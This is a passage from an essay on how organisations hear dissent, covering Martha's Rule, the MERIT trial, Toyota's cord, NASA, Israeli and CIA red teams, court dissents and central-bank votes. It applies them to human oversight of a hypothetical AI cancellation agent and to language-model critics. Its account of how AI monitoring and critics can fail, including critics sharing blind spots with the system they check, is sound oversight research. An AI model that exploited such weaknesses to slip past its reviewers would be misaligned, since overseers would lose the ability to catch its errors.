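Monthly calls rose from 248 in September 2024 to 1,180 in March 2026, partly because more hospitals joined. But calls per reporting hospital site also rose, from 1.7 a month to 5.5. England has about 1.5 million hospital admissions a month, so the March 2026 figure is roughly one call for every 1,300 admissions. At the same rate, the telephone company whose agent makes 5,000 decisions a day would receive about four challenges a day, few enough for an independent reviewer to examine each one properly.

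### Whether the calls save lives

These counts have no comparison group, so they can't show how many patients would have done worse without the call. The treating team might have noticed the problem an hour later and ordered the same transfer. A hospital that responds badly to ordinary requests could also have many successful Martha's Rule calls, so the channel would look more effective where care is worse.

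NHS England's figures give some evidence of what would have happened without the calls. Hospitals already use early warning scores, which combine measurements such as heart rate and temperature, to decide when staff should call for help. Hospitals had recorded a score before 2,255 of the deterioration calls made between June 2025 and March 2026. In 1,816 of these cases the score would not have triggered a review, yet 1,248 of those calls (69%) led to a transfer or another change in treatment. The callers had evidently noticed things that the score missed. This doesn't show that nobody else would have noticed them, and NHS England warns against using the figures to compare the two methods statistically. But the figures are a good reason to let people challenge an automatic rule even when it shows no problem.

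The independent evaluation has so far looked mostly at how hospitals introduced the rule. *National formative evaluation of the implementation of Martha's Rule in English acute providers* (Thana, Fylan and colleagues, 2026) sets out a study of three hospital sites, based mainly on observation and interviews. According to NHS England's summary of the interim report, patients, families and staff felt that the rule helped them be heard, but hospitals needed to get better at telling patients what they had done after a call.

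A larger evaluation is under way. The *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation*, from NIHR, the public body that funds health research in England, describes a three-year study of deaths, intensive care admissions, workload and cost at 221 hospital sites. One question it lists as unanswered is whether the rule reduces deterioration across all groups of patients. This will be hard to answer because the rule now covers acute hospitals across the country, so researchers will mostly have to compare each hospital with its own past.

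The government is expanding Martha's Rule before the results are in. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026) announced the maternity expansion in June, and Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports that the rule will also be extended to every emergency department by March 2028.

### Families who never call

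For a mother who thinks her child is dying, the benefit of a successful challenge is enormous and a phone call takes almost no effort. The filing condition implies that she should call even if she thinks success is unlikely, but she can do so only if she knows the option exists.

In *Patient and relative understanding of Martha's Rule*, Jeffrey, Edwards and colleagues (2026) interviewed 168 patients and relatives at a Welsh hospital that had run and advertised a service similar to Martha's Rule for more than two years. Only 11 had heard of it, and six of those were healthcare workers. Seven people said they would already have used the service if they had known about it. The study covered one hospital, and the interviewers left out people who could not read the leaflet, so awareness among all patients may have been lower. In England, where Martha's parents have campaigned in the national press,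 32% of people in a September 2025 survey had heard of Martha's Rule.

Some people who learn about the service are still afraid to use it. One mother in the Welsh study worried that staff would treat her child worse if they saw the outside team arrive. Another said it "feels like whistleblowing". Déom and colleagues found similar fears in many of their studies. They also found nurses who worried about professional repercussions if a family in their care called for help. In three studies, staff chose which families to tell about the service, partly by guessing who might misuse it. The people running a channel can therefore reduce its use by choosing whom to tell about it.

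Staff also worry about getting too many calls. Déom and colleagues report that hospital workers often expected many calls before a service began, but that few came. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), however, an anonymous outreach nurse says their hospital had received five to ten calls a month for years under a local scheme, but wider publicity has brought more calls about complaints and waiting times. The nurse wants hospitals to offer other routes for these. That seems better than discouraging calls, since a frightened relative can't be expected to know which symptoms count as acute deterioration.

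### The MERIT trial

Australian researchers had already tested a similar idea for staff in a randomised trial called MERIT. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (Hillman, Chen and colleagues, 2005) describes how the researchers randomly assigned 12 hospitals to introduce emergency teams and 11 to carry on as usual. Ward staff could call the team as soon as a patient met set criteria, rather than waiting for the patient's heart to stop.

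Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult than anticipated*, report that the hospitals spent four months teaching staff when and how to call the team, putting up posters and attaching the calling criteria to every identity badge. The researchers then measured results for six months.

Staff in the hospitals with the new teams made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions was 5.31 per 1,000 in hospitals with the teams and 5.86 in those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

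One likely reason is that staff often didn't call. Among patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%. The criteria also missed more than half of the patients urgently admitted to intensive care, according to *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the plan for a later trial. Together, these figures imply that staff had called the team under its criteria for fewer than 15% of all urgently admitted patients. This figure leaves out patients whom the team treated early enough to keep out of intensive care, so it may understate the team's usefulness.

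MERIT was also too small to rule out a benefit from emergency teams. The researchers had planned to detect a 30% reduction in bad outcomes, but these were rarer and varied more between hospitals than expected. They later estimated that they would have needed more than 100 hospitals. Still, the trial shows that a hospital can nearly triple the number of calls without measurably improving patient outcomes, which is a good reason to be careful about treating the rising number of Martha's Rule calls as evidence that patients are doing better.

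Later evidence suggests that the teams might help if staff called them more. A reanalysis of the MERIT data, summarised by AHRQ PSNet, a US patient safety site, linked earlier calls to fewer cardiac arrests. This is only a correlation, and hospitals whose staff call early may be better in other ways. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* studied one hospital that spent 12 months preparing staff. It recorded 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients, more than five times the MERIT rate, and found lower long-term mortality.

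Staff at other hospitals with such teams have missed cases too. *Documenting Rapid Response System afferent limb failure and associated patient outcomes* (Trinkle and Flabouris, 2011) found that in 23% of 575 emergencies, the patient's record from the previous day showed a reason to call the team, but nobody had called.

### Stopping the line

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who sees a defect or falls behind pulls a cord or presses a button. A light shows where the problem is, and a team leader comes over. If the leader fixes the problem before the car reaches the end of that worker's section, he cancels the signal and the line never stops. Otherwise, that part of the line stops until he is satisfied that it can restart.

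The worker therefore only has to decide whether she needs help, not whether the problem is worth stopping production for. The line stops by default if she doesn't get help in time. Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant reported that each worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and that one of those pulls typically stopped the line. A worker who asks for help that often has little reason to see any one pull as an accusation.

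Companies in oil, construction and other hazardous industries give workers stop-work authority, which lets anyone who thinks a job is unsafe halt it. Work normally restarts once a supervisor and the workers agree that the danger has gone. Using this authority is a much bigger step than pulling Toyota's cord, because the job stops before anyone has checked whether the worker is right.

In August 2012, workers at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a leaking pipe. They had stop-work authority, but the unit kept running while crews tried to find the source of the leak. The pipe then ruptured, engulfing 19 employees in a cloud of vapour. Eighteen escaped before the vapour caught fire, and a firefighter inside a fire engine escaped through the flames. After investigating, the US Chemical Safety Board criticised the decision to keep the unit running. Shutting down a refinery unit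 is expensive and can itself be dangerous, so a worker who is unsure has strong reasons to wait for more evidence. An overseer whose only way to question an AI agent was to shut it down would have similar reasons to wait.

### NASA after Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for images of the damage, but managers did not pursue them. The shuttle broke up on re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had in effect asked the engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove that it was safe. The engineers couldn't prove it was unsafe without the images.

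The board recommended an independent technical authority to control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. It would have its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA now has separate authorities for engineering, safety and health that report outside the chain of command of the project they check. Under its formal dissent process, someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it or ask for the disagreement to go to the next level of management. The two sides then set out the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the head of the agency.

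Boeing's Starliner capsule tested these arrangements in 2024. In June, it took two astronauts to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight, and five of its thrusters failed as it approached. Boeing maintained that the capsule could bring the crew home safely, but NASA's specialists were not sure the thrusters would keep working. After weeks of argument, NASA's leaders decided in August to send Starliner back without its crew. The astronauts, whose trip was meant to last about a week, returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

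Starliner landed safely without its crew, but that doesn't prove the doubters wrong. A capsule with a one in twenty chance of disaster would still usually land safely. NASA could be cautious because it had another spacecraft available.

NASA's later investigation, published in February 2026, criticized how the agency had reached the decision, which had looked like a success for dissent. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency had let its wish for a second company able to fly astronauts influence engineering and operational decisions. Arguments over how to bring the crew home had become unprofessional, and some staff told investigators that colleagues had dismissed views that didn't fit the desired outcome. Staff had a formal right to dissent, and NASA had independent authorities, but neither stopped people from making dissent unpleasant.

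### Why people use some channels more than others

Toyota's cord is the most heavily used of these channels. A worker can pull it without evidence or a form, someone answers within about a minute, and that person can usually fix the problem. If the worker was wrong, the pull has taken a few seconds of the team leader's time. Martha's Rule also requires no proof, and hospitals still help with most of the calls that turn out not to concern acute deterioration. But the caller has to bypass the people looking after her child, whereas a Toyota worker calls her own team leader.

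Nobody has tested these features one at a time. MERIT tested a whole package, and car workers, nurses and relatives differ in too many ways for their rates of use to show which feature matters most. The MERIT results do suggest that making it easy to call a skilled team isn't enough. Hospital staff carried the criteria for calling on their badges and still often failed to call, perhaps because calls were rare and drew attention to a patient whom colleagues thought they had under control.

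Toyota's method would be easiest to copy where work passes through steps that someone can safely delay. The telephone company's overseer could press a button marked "check this" while the agent was preparing a cancellation. The agent would keep preparing it but would not disconnect the line until a reviewer had cleared the case. The overseer would not need to be sure that the agent was wrong, because if the agent was right, the customer would only keep his phone a little longer.

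## Devil's advocates and red teams

People pull a cord or phone an outreach team only if they decide that something is wrong. An organisation can also make objecting part of somebody's job. A devil's advocate is a person or unit assigned to argue against the prevailing view, whatever they believe. A red team plays the opponent, looking for weaknesses in a plan as an enemy, a hacker or a competitor would.

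The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, where for almost 400 years an official called the promoter of the faith argued against candidates for sainthood. Pope John Paul II removed most of that role in 1983. *The Devil's Advocate* (Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza, 2023), a Hebrew book about Israeli intelligence, points out that the number of new saints then soared, though the same reforms also simplified the rest of the process.

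How much an appointed critic can achieve depends partly on how her role is set up. If her boss is responsible for the view she is attacking, she has a reason to go easy on it. If she sees only a finished summary, she can find faults in its reasoning but may not notice what it omits. At the telephone company, a critic who read only the agent's summary of three unpaid bills would never find the payments under the old account number. It also matters whether she addresses the people who reached the conclusion or those who will act on it, and whether anyone has to answer her.

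### Israel's review department

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel after the head of Israeli military intelligence had told the government that war was unlikely. The Agranat Commission, the state inquiry that followed, found that national leaders had received only this assessment. *Between Two Failures*, Bar-Joseph's Hebrew comparison of the failures of 1973 and 2023, reports that analysts disagreed openly among themselves and that one section head spent the week before the war trying to convince colleagues that it was coming. The intelligence chief left these disagreements out of his briefings to the cabinet.

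After the war, military intelligence created a review department to check the quality of its research and argue the opposite case, especially on whether an enemy was about to attack. Israelis know it as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that roughly means "the opposite is more likely".

The department answered to the head of military intelligence, who was also responsible for the assessments it criticised. Sternberg and his co-authors think the department was most effective when the intelligence chief trusted the person running it, according to *Intelligence Supervision*, INSS's review of their book. A former deputy foreign minister argues in The Jerusalem Post that an officer in such a post would struggle to win promotion from the people he was criticising.

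The department was also tiny. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) cites an Israeli press report that it had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists. According to the Jerusalem Post article, the department's staff relied mainly on research summaries because they could not keep up with the raw intelligence. They therefore saw most of the evidence only after the analysts they were supposed to challenge had selected and interpreted it.

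A critic who does the job well could find it harder to keep doing it. INSS describes the founding idea as "to shock, upset, shake, and destabilize". This can damage her relations with the analysts, and she can lose her place in their discussions. Sternberg and his co-authors recommend combining confrontation with dialogue, so that analysts take the criticism as help rather than a personal attack.

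### Four warnings before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas launched an attack from Gaza in which about 1,200 people died and the attackers took 251 hostages. Israeli military intelligence had believed that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet. The head of the review department says he had challenged that belief four times in the previous three weeks, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*:

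| Date | Form | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Written note | Military and political decision-makers |
| 26 September | Second written note | Military and political decision-makers |
| 26 September | Speech | Annual strategic assessment session of military intelligence |
| 27 September | Oral argument | Weekly debate before the head of military intelligence |

This account comes from press reports. Israel's Channel 12 quoted a letter, written by the officer on 3 December, eight weeks after the attack, in which he described the warnings. He had an obvious interest in showing that he had warned people, but he also said that the two notes went to every senior decision-maker, so inventing them would have been risky.

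He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. The passages quoted in English give no date, place or method of attack. Hanauer and Connell cite a headline from Channel 12's website in which he says he had imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts". A warning of such attacks would have been valuable, but they are much smaller in scale than an invasion by thousands of fighters.

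Israeli specialists do not agree that the department dissented. Kuperwasser, who used to head the research division whose work the department reviewed, writes in *The "Perfect Storm" That Led to the Intelligence Failure of 7 October* that it is not known whether the department published a different view on Gaza, and that if it did, it influenced nobody. Bar-Joseph writes that, as far as is known, only a few junior people challenged the belief that Hamas was deterred. Bar-Joseph may not count someone whose job was to disagree, which would suggest that people discount dissent from someone in that role.

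### Why the warnings had no effect

The later inquiries mostly explain the failure in general terms. The army's own investigation, published in part in February 2025, found that the army had wrongly assumed Hamas did not want a major war and was not preparing for one, according to NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). Bar-Joseph quotes the investigation's finding that the research culture lacked criticism, doubt and argument. JNS reports that an expert panel later reviewed 25 inquiries, interviewed 80 officials and concluded that the available intelligence "could and should have led to an alert".

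According to Kuperwasser, the department lost influence over the years mainly because everyone knew that it did not necessarily believe the opposite view it presented. A general who received one of the September notes could take it as a sincere warning, or he could assume the department was just doing its job and see no need to act.

The army also bypassed the department about two weeks before the attack. The general in charge of the Gaza border asked military intelligence to review its assessment of Hamas. The service gave the task to the head of the Palestinian desk in its research division, who concluded that there was no reason to change the assessment. Hanauer and Connell had described a request by the army's chief of staff, made in the early hours of 7 October, as the first known from a senior leader for an alternative analysis of Gaza. If Kuperwasser is right, the general asked for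 a review early enough to act on it, but the request went to the people whose assessment was in question.

Hanauer and Connell doubt that the department could have persuaded leaders who were so sure of themselves, however many staff it had. Sincere dissenters also failed to persuade their superiors. A sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, warned that Hamas was rehearsing an invasion plan that the Israelis had captured and called Jericho Wall. A senior officer replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." Women soldiers who watched the border reported increasing activity near the fence, and one said that a commander had threatened her with a court martial if she kept talking about "nonsense".

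Israeli intelligence had another procedure for people like the sergeant. Since the 1970s, it had required anyone who disagreed with the official assessment to circulate a document called a "different opinion". Kuperwasser says that staff hardly ever did so and that nobody filed one before 7 October. The sergeant, who had the detailed evidence, wrote to a limited list of people instead, so her warning did not reach the top leaders. The head of the review department had access to those leaders, but the argument he later described was about diplomacy and Palestinian politics, not exercises at the fence.

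The leaders would not have had to accept either warning in full to act on it. Kuperwasser illustrates this by supposing that, on the night before the attack, analysts had put the chance that Hamas was planning a limited ground attack at 30%, and the chance that any such attack was imminent also at 30%. The chance of an imminent attack would then have been 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. An officer could think an attack very unlikely and still see good reason to wake the troops. But analysts did not normally state how confident they were, so the review department had to argue against a flat statement that Hamas was deterred.

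After the attack, the head of military intelligence decided to turn the department into an autonomous brigade with powers beyond research and assessment, according to Milshtein in *The operation in Gaza required immediate foresight*. The Jerusalem Post article goes further and proposes a body outside the defence establishment, with access to raw intelligence and a duty to report to the prime minister and parliament. Such a body would make the critics' careers safer and give them better evidence. It could also leave them further from the analysts' daily discussions, and a prime minister who shared the prevailing view would not have to change his mind.

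### The CIA's Red Cell

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) set up its Red Cell within days of the 11 September 2001 attacks. The director, George Tenet, wanted a small group of analysts to write short, speculative papers that other parts of the agency would not. The Red Cell could choose neglected questions to explore, whereas the Israeli department mainly tested its own service's assessments. In a 2010 paper that WikiLeaks later published, the Red Cell considered what might happen if foreign governments came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism.

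For his book *Red Team* (2015), Micah Zenko interviewed people who wrote the Red Cell's papers and people who read them, and found that the papers had an appreciative audience among senior officials. This is weak evidence of influence, because officials may enjoy a provocative paper and then do what they had already planned. No one had to respond to the Red Cell, so there is no equivalent of a reversal rate.

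The hunt for Osama bin Laden shows more clearly how a red team can affect a decision. In 2011 some CIA analysts were as much as 95% sure that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The National Counterterrorism Center, a separate agency, had a red team re-examine the evidence, and the team's lowest estimate was 40%. President Obama later said he had treated the odds as roughly even. He ordered the raid anyway, and bin Laden was there.

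The red team moved the estimate away from the truth, but it didn't necessarily do harm. The analysts could not have known they were right, and a president who thinks the house may belong to someone else has more reason to send soldiers, who can check who is there, than to bomb it.

Critics can also make an assessment worse, and whoever appoints them can largely decide the direction of their criticism in advance. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, called Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet power. Team B's dissent was sincere, because its members already believed that the agency was too complacent. They predicted that the Soviet Union would have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. It had 235, according to Anne Hessing Cahn's *Team B: The Trillion Dollar Experiment* (1993).

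### Experiments on assigned dissent

In real cases, nobody knows what leaders would have done without the critic. Experiments can compare groups that had one with groups that did not. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, gave groups a business problem and one of three ways to solve it:

- **Consensus:** members talked freely until they agreed.
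- **Devil's advocacy:** some members proposed a solution and others criticised it, without having to offer one of their own.
- **Dialectical inquiry:** some members proposed a solution, and others built a rival one on opposite assumptions before the two sides debated.

Both kinds of organised conflict led to better recommendations than consensus and brought out sounder assumptions, with dialectical inquiry doing best on assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were happier with the process, accepted the decision more readily and were keener to work together again. An organisation that chose a method by how participants felt about it would therefore have picked consensus, which gave the worst results.

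Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that devil's advocacy worked better than simply giving people an expert's recommendation. It did not find a reliable advantage over the same baseline for dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also produce a complete alternative. This supports using devil's advocacy, which also takes less time because the critic only has to find faults.

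These studies compared assigned criticism with little or no criticism. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared assigned criticism with authentic dissent, where the dissenter believes what they argue. They tested three kinds of devil's advocate, varying what other participants knew about the advocate's real opinion. The authentic dissenter stimulated more and better ideas than any of the three. In another experiment the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

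Genuine disagreement also reduced bias in a group's search for information more than devil's advocacy did. In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members had independently favoured the same option, while in others one member disagreed. The researchers also told some groups to use devil's advocacy, then checked whether each group mainly asked for information that supported its preferred option. A member who really disagreed reduced this bias more, partly because the disagreement made the group less confident.

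A dissenter can help a group even when the dissenter is wrong. Schulz-Hardt and other colleagues later gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision in which each member held different facts about four candidates. The groups could identify the best candidate only by pooling what they knew. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate at the start almost never found the best one. Groups that disagreed at the start found the best candidate more often, even when every member's first choice was wrong, and more often still when one member's first choice was right. Disagreement made them discuss the facts longer and more thoroughly.

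All these experiments used temporary groups with little at stake. Nobody risked a career by disagreeing or had spent years defending one of the options. The experiments are good evidence about how dissent affects thinking, but weaker evidence about what happens when a junior official presents a dissenting view to a minister.

### Why listeners discount a role

It can be quite rational to pay less attention to a devil's advocate. Suppose leaders think there is a 5% chance that an assessment is wrong. If the advocate objects to every assessment, the fact that she has objected tells them nothing, and the chance remains 5% until they consider her arguments. Now suppose a sincere colleague objects to 60% of wrong assessments and 10% of correct ones. When he objects, the chance that the assessment is wrong rises to

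(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24%

When someone objects because he believes a decision is wrong, his objection is worth taking seriously even before he explains it. A devil's advocate objects because it is her role, so the weight of her objection depends entirely on her argument, which busy people may not read.

A sincere dissenter can lose this advantage if colleagues start treating him as a devil's advocate. James Thomson, who worked on Asia policy in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, described this happening to George Ball in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, sincerely opposed sending more troops to Vietnam. His colleagues made him their in-house devil's advocate and invited him to speak from time to time, but this use of his dissent was symbolic. Ball could feel that he had stood up for his views, the others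 could feel that they had heard both sides, and the escalation went on.

Even so, assigned dissent has one big advantage over sincere dissent, because managers can arrange it but can't order someone to have doubts. When everyone agrees, as nearly everyone in Israeli intelligence seems to have done about Hamas, the realistic alternative to a devil's advocate may be no dissent at all, and the experiments suggest that this is worse. An advocate may also make it easier for others to speak, since an analyst with private doubts can agree with the advocate instead of being the first to object.

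Organisations could reduce the discount by letting the advocate raise no objection when she thinks an assessment is sound. Her objections would then carry information, as the sincere colleague's do. She could also state separately how likely she thinks the prevailing view is to be wrong. A recipient of the September 2023 notes would have learned more from "I am required to argue this, and I think there is a 20% chance it is true" than from the argument alone.

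### Language models as critics

A language model can play devil's advocate at any hour, and unlike an employee, it doesn't risk its career by dissenting. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. Groups made decisions using recommendations from an AI system, and a language model raised objections. The researchers compared four versions, in which the language model argued against either the AI system's recommendation or the majority of the group, and either took part in the conversation or just posted its objections.

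The researchers found some evidence that arguing against the AI's recommendation helped groups follow its good advice and reject its bad advice. The objections usually didn't make people feel they were doing much more work, and people rated the devil's advocates that could converse as more cooperative.

People may also find it easier to accept opposition from a machine. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues formed 12 groups of four, each with three senior members and one junior, and had a language model offer counterarguments. Participants were more satisfied with the discussion and the result, especially those in the minority. Organised conflict had the opposite effect in the 1986 experiment. But Lee and colleagues studied how people felt, so their results don't show that decisions improved.

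It is easy to make an overseer doubt an AI system, but that helps only if she doubts the decisions it got wrong. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. An AI critic flags 16 of the wrong decisions (80%) and 98 of the right ones (10%).

| What the overseer does with the 114 flagged decisions | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|
| Leaves them all alone | 20 |
| Reverses them all | 102 |
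| Judges 80% of them correctly | About 27 |
| Judges 90% of them correctly | About 15 |

The four errors the critic missed remain in every case. The overseer has to judge about 86% of the flagged decisions correctly to do as well as she would by ignoring the critic. The critic is good by most standards, but it still does harm if it leaves her suspicious and no better informed.

Experiments that measured accuracy have had mixed results. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si and colleagues (2024) asked people to check factual claims. People who saw a single explanation from a language model relied on it too much when it was wrong. When the model argued both that the claim was true and that it was false, this over-reliance fell, but people were not significantly more accurate than those using a search engine.

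Rahman and colleagues (2025) found a clearer gain in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. People judged claims about COVID-19 after hearing either from one AI adviser or from two that argued opposite sides. Those who heard the debate did 10% better overall. The gain was 15.2% for people with mainstream views and 4.7% for sceptics, who had more to correct. The single adviser could mislead people unopposed, and a debate might add less where people can already look at good evidence for themselves.

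AI critics have been good at finding errors in computer code, where a person can often check whether a reported bug is real. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code written by other models. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, and reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors. It also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms, so their main contribution in this task was to reject bad objections.

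How the critic presents its case also seems to matter. Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people who used an AI assistant to fact-check AI output. The assistant's help made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only the search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. At the telephone company, a critic should therefore show the overseer the payments under the old account number instead of just telling her that the cancellation is 80% likely to be wrong.

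An AI critic may also share the blind spots of the system it checks, particularly if a company builds both from the same model. After 1973, Israel tried to avoid shared blind spots by letting several organisations assess threats independently. By October 2023, at least five bodies had some responsibility for warning of an attack from Gaza. Kuperwasser says they used similar information and methods, hardly argued with one another, and all got it wrong.

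## Recorded minority opinions

A minority opinion is a written record of why some members of a deciding body disagreed with the result. Without one, the decision goes out in the group's name, the objections often leave no trace, and later readers assume that everyone agreed. Courts publish minority opinions with their judgments, some central banks name the members who voted against an interest rate decision, and US intelligence agencies can write their objections into a joint assessment.

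Suppose three managers at the telephone company must approve any change to the agent's cancellation rules. Two approve a new rule, but the third thinks it will go wrong for customers whose account numbers have changed. The other two can move on without answering her if she only says so, but if her written reasons will appear next to theirs, they have to answer her or let readers wonder why they didn't. An overseer who notices strange cancellations six months later will know where to look first. By then the company can also compare her prediction with what happened.

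### Why judges avoid dissenting

Federal judges in the United States have their jobs for life, so they can dissent without fear of dismissal. Even so, they dissent less often than they disagree, according to *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (2011) by Epstein, Landes and Posner. In the paper's sample of 1,025 published decisions by federal appeals courts, 80 had a dissent, or just under 8%, compared with 62% of cases at the Supreme Court.

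Judges don't have to dissent, and doing so takes effort. It also makes work for colleagues, because the judge writing for the majority may have to revise the opinion to answer the objections. Majority opinions in the appeals courts averaged 4,733 words when someone dissented, 41% more than the 3,354 words when nobody did (the paper's introduction gives a lower figure of about 20%). Difficult cases could produce both long opinions and dissents, but the gap remained about 1,400 words after the researchers adjusted for the court's caseload, the type of case and whether the court had reversed the decision below.

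Majorities do not always answer a dissent. At the Supreme Court, a single dissent was associated with a majority opinion about 1,000 words longer if the majority mentioned the dissent. If the majority did not mention it, the difference was under 300 words and could have been due to chance. Corley and Ward (2020), in *Intracourt dialogue*, found that majorities were more likely to discuss dissents that had a negative tone, were formally argued, cited many precedents and had support from justices of differing ideologies.

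The Supreme Court has nine justices and an appeals panel usually has three judges, so there are more people who might disagree. Epstein and his co-authors use a simple model to check how much this matters. If each judge independently favours one side with probability p, and a judge who disagrees with the majority is willing to dissent with probability d, the chance of at least one dissent among n judges is

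d × [1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ]

With p = 0.7 and d = 1, the model predicts dissents in 63% of cases with three judges and 96% with nine. Dissents are therefore about one and a half times as common on the larger court in the model, but they are nearly eight times as common in reality. The researchers attribute much of the remaining gap to "dissent aversion", which they think is stronger in the appeals courts.

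Another possibility is that appeals cases are easier. With p = 0.97, the formula gives a dissent in about 9% of three-judge cases even if every judge who disagrees says so. The link between workload and dissent is better evidence of reluctance. In the twelve regional appeals courts, a 10% rise in cases per judge went with a fall of about 7% in the dissent rate. The researchers did not adjust for how hard the cases were, so busier courts may have had more easy ones. But if workload does discourage judges from dissenting, it will probably discourage people reviewing AI decisions even more, since they may have only minutes for each one.

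Dissenting also brings judges few visible benefits. Of the 80 appeals court dissents, 72 were never cited by a later decision of the same court. The main benefit may be attracting a higher court's attention. The Supreme Court agreed to hear 1.7% of appeals without a dissent in the lower court and 9.0% of those with one. This comparison doesn't control for other reasons to take a case, but Epstein and colleagues note that studies with such controls found a similar pattern. A senior AI reviewer who can examine only a few decisions could likewise use dissents to help choose which ones.

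Citation counts also leave out the influence a dissent can have before the court publishes its ruling. A judge who feels strongly can threaten to dissent, and the others may narrow their ruling to keep her vote. The dissents that get published are then the ones that failed to persuade, which would help explain why later judges so rarely cite them.

### How often dissenters win later

Rachael Hinkle and Michael Nelson examined 5,795 Supreme Court dissents written between 1937 and 2014. According to SCOTUSblog's *Academic highlight*, later majority opinions cited 923 of them, or about 16%, at least once without criticism. That share overstates how often dissenters win, because a court can cite a dissent without adopting its argument. Outright reversals are much rarer, according to Quartz's *Fewer than 2% of Supreme Court rulings are ever overturned*, though a court can also adopt a dissenter's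 reasoning without formally overturning anything.

In a 1983 dissent in an abortion case, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor proposed judging restrictions by whether they placed an "undue burden" on women, and the Supreme Court applied that test nine years later. In 2022 the court abandoned the test along with the constitutional right to abortion. A later majority's approval therefore shows that a dissent had influence, not that it was correct. There will often be a better way to check a human reviewer's dissent from an AI decision. For example, a company can eventually find out whether a customer had paid his bill.

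### Votes and voices at central banks

The Federal Reserve's interest rate committee, the Federal Open Market Committee, has 12 voting members and publishes each member's vote. Meade (2005) compared these votes with transcripts of the meetings under Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed from 1987 to 2006. Members voiced disagreement with the proposed interest rate about 30% of the time but voted against it only about 7.5% of the time. Meade also cites a study of the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, when justices disagreed in 40% of private votes and 9% of published ones. At the Bank of England, official dissent averaged 17% in the years after mid-1998.

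Part of the difference comes from what each committee expects of its members. Bank of England members vote for the interest rate they think is right. Fed members have traditionally argued in private and then supported a common decision, which has historically followed the chair's preference much more closely than any other member's, according to the University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025).

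This makes it hard to interpret a unanimous vote. Lacker (2024), a former president of the Richmond Fed, treats the scarcity of dissenting votes, together with increasingly similar public statements, as strong evidence that policymakers' views had become less diverse. Meade's figures suggest that the votes alone are weak evidence of this, because most disagreement in Greenspan's time did not lead to a dissenting vote.

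Dissent at the Fed has since increased. In 2025, dissents by its governors, the members based in Washington, reached their highest level since the late 1990s. In December 2025 the committee voted 9 to 3 to cut interest rates, with one dissenter wanting a larger cut and two wanting none. In January 2026 it voted 10 to 2 to leave rates unchanged. The Bank of England was even more divided. In August 2025 the nine members of its rate-setting committee split three ways and, for the first time, had to vote again. They then voted 5 to 4 to cut rates. They split 5 to 4 again in December, when they cut rates, and in February 2026, when they left them unchanged.

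Dissent can increase without honest disagreement increasing. All the governors who dissented over interest rates in 2025 wanted them lower, while President Trump was publicly demanding lower rates and choosing the next chair. They may well have believed what they argued, but a public vote can also show loyalty to someone outside the committee. MUFG's *New Era of Fed FOMC Dissent Expected* (2026) forecast a lasting rise in dissent, whose size would depend on who became chair and how politicised the Fed's policy became.

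Dissenting may also harm the dissenter. Metals Mine's *Why Fed Officials Rarely Vote Against the Chair* describes a National Bureau of Economic Research paper which found that Fed officials who vote against the majority are less likely to influence later policy. Colleagues might be punishing them, or dissenters might hold views that most of the committee would have rejected anyway.

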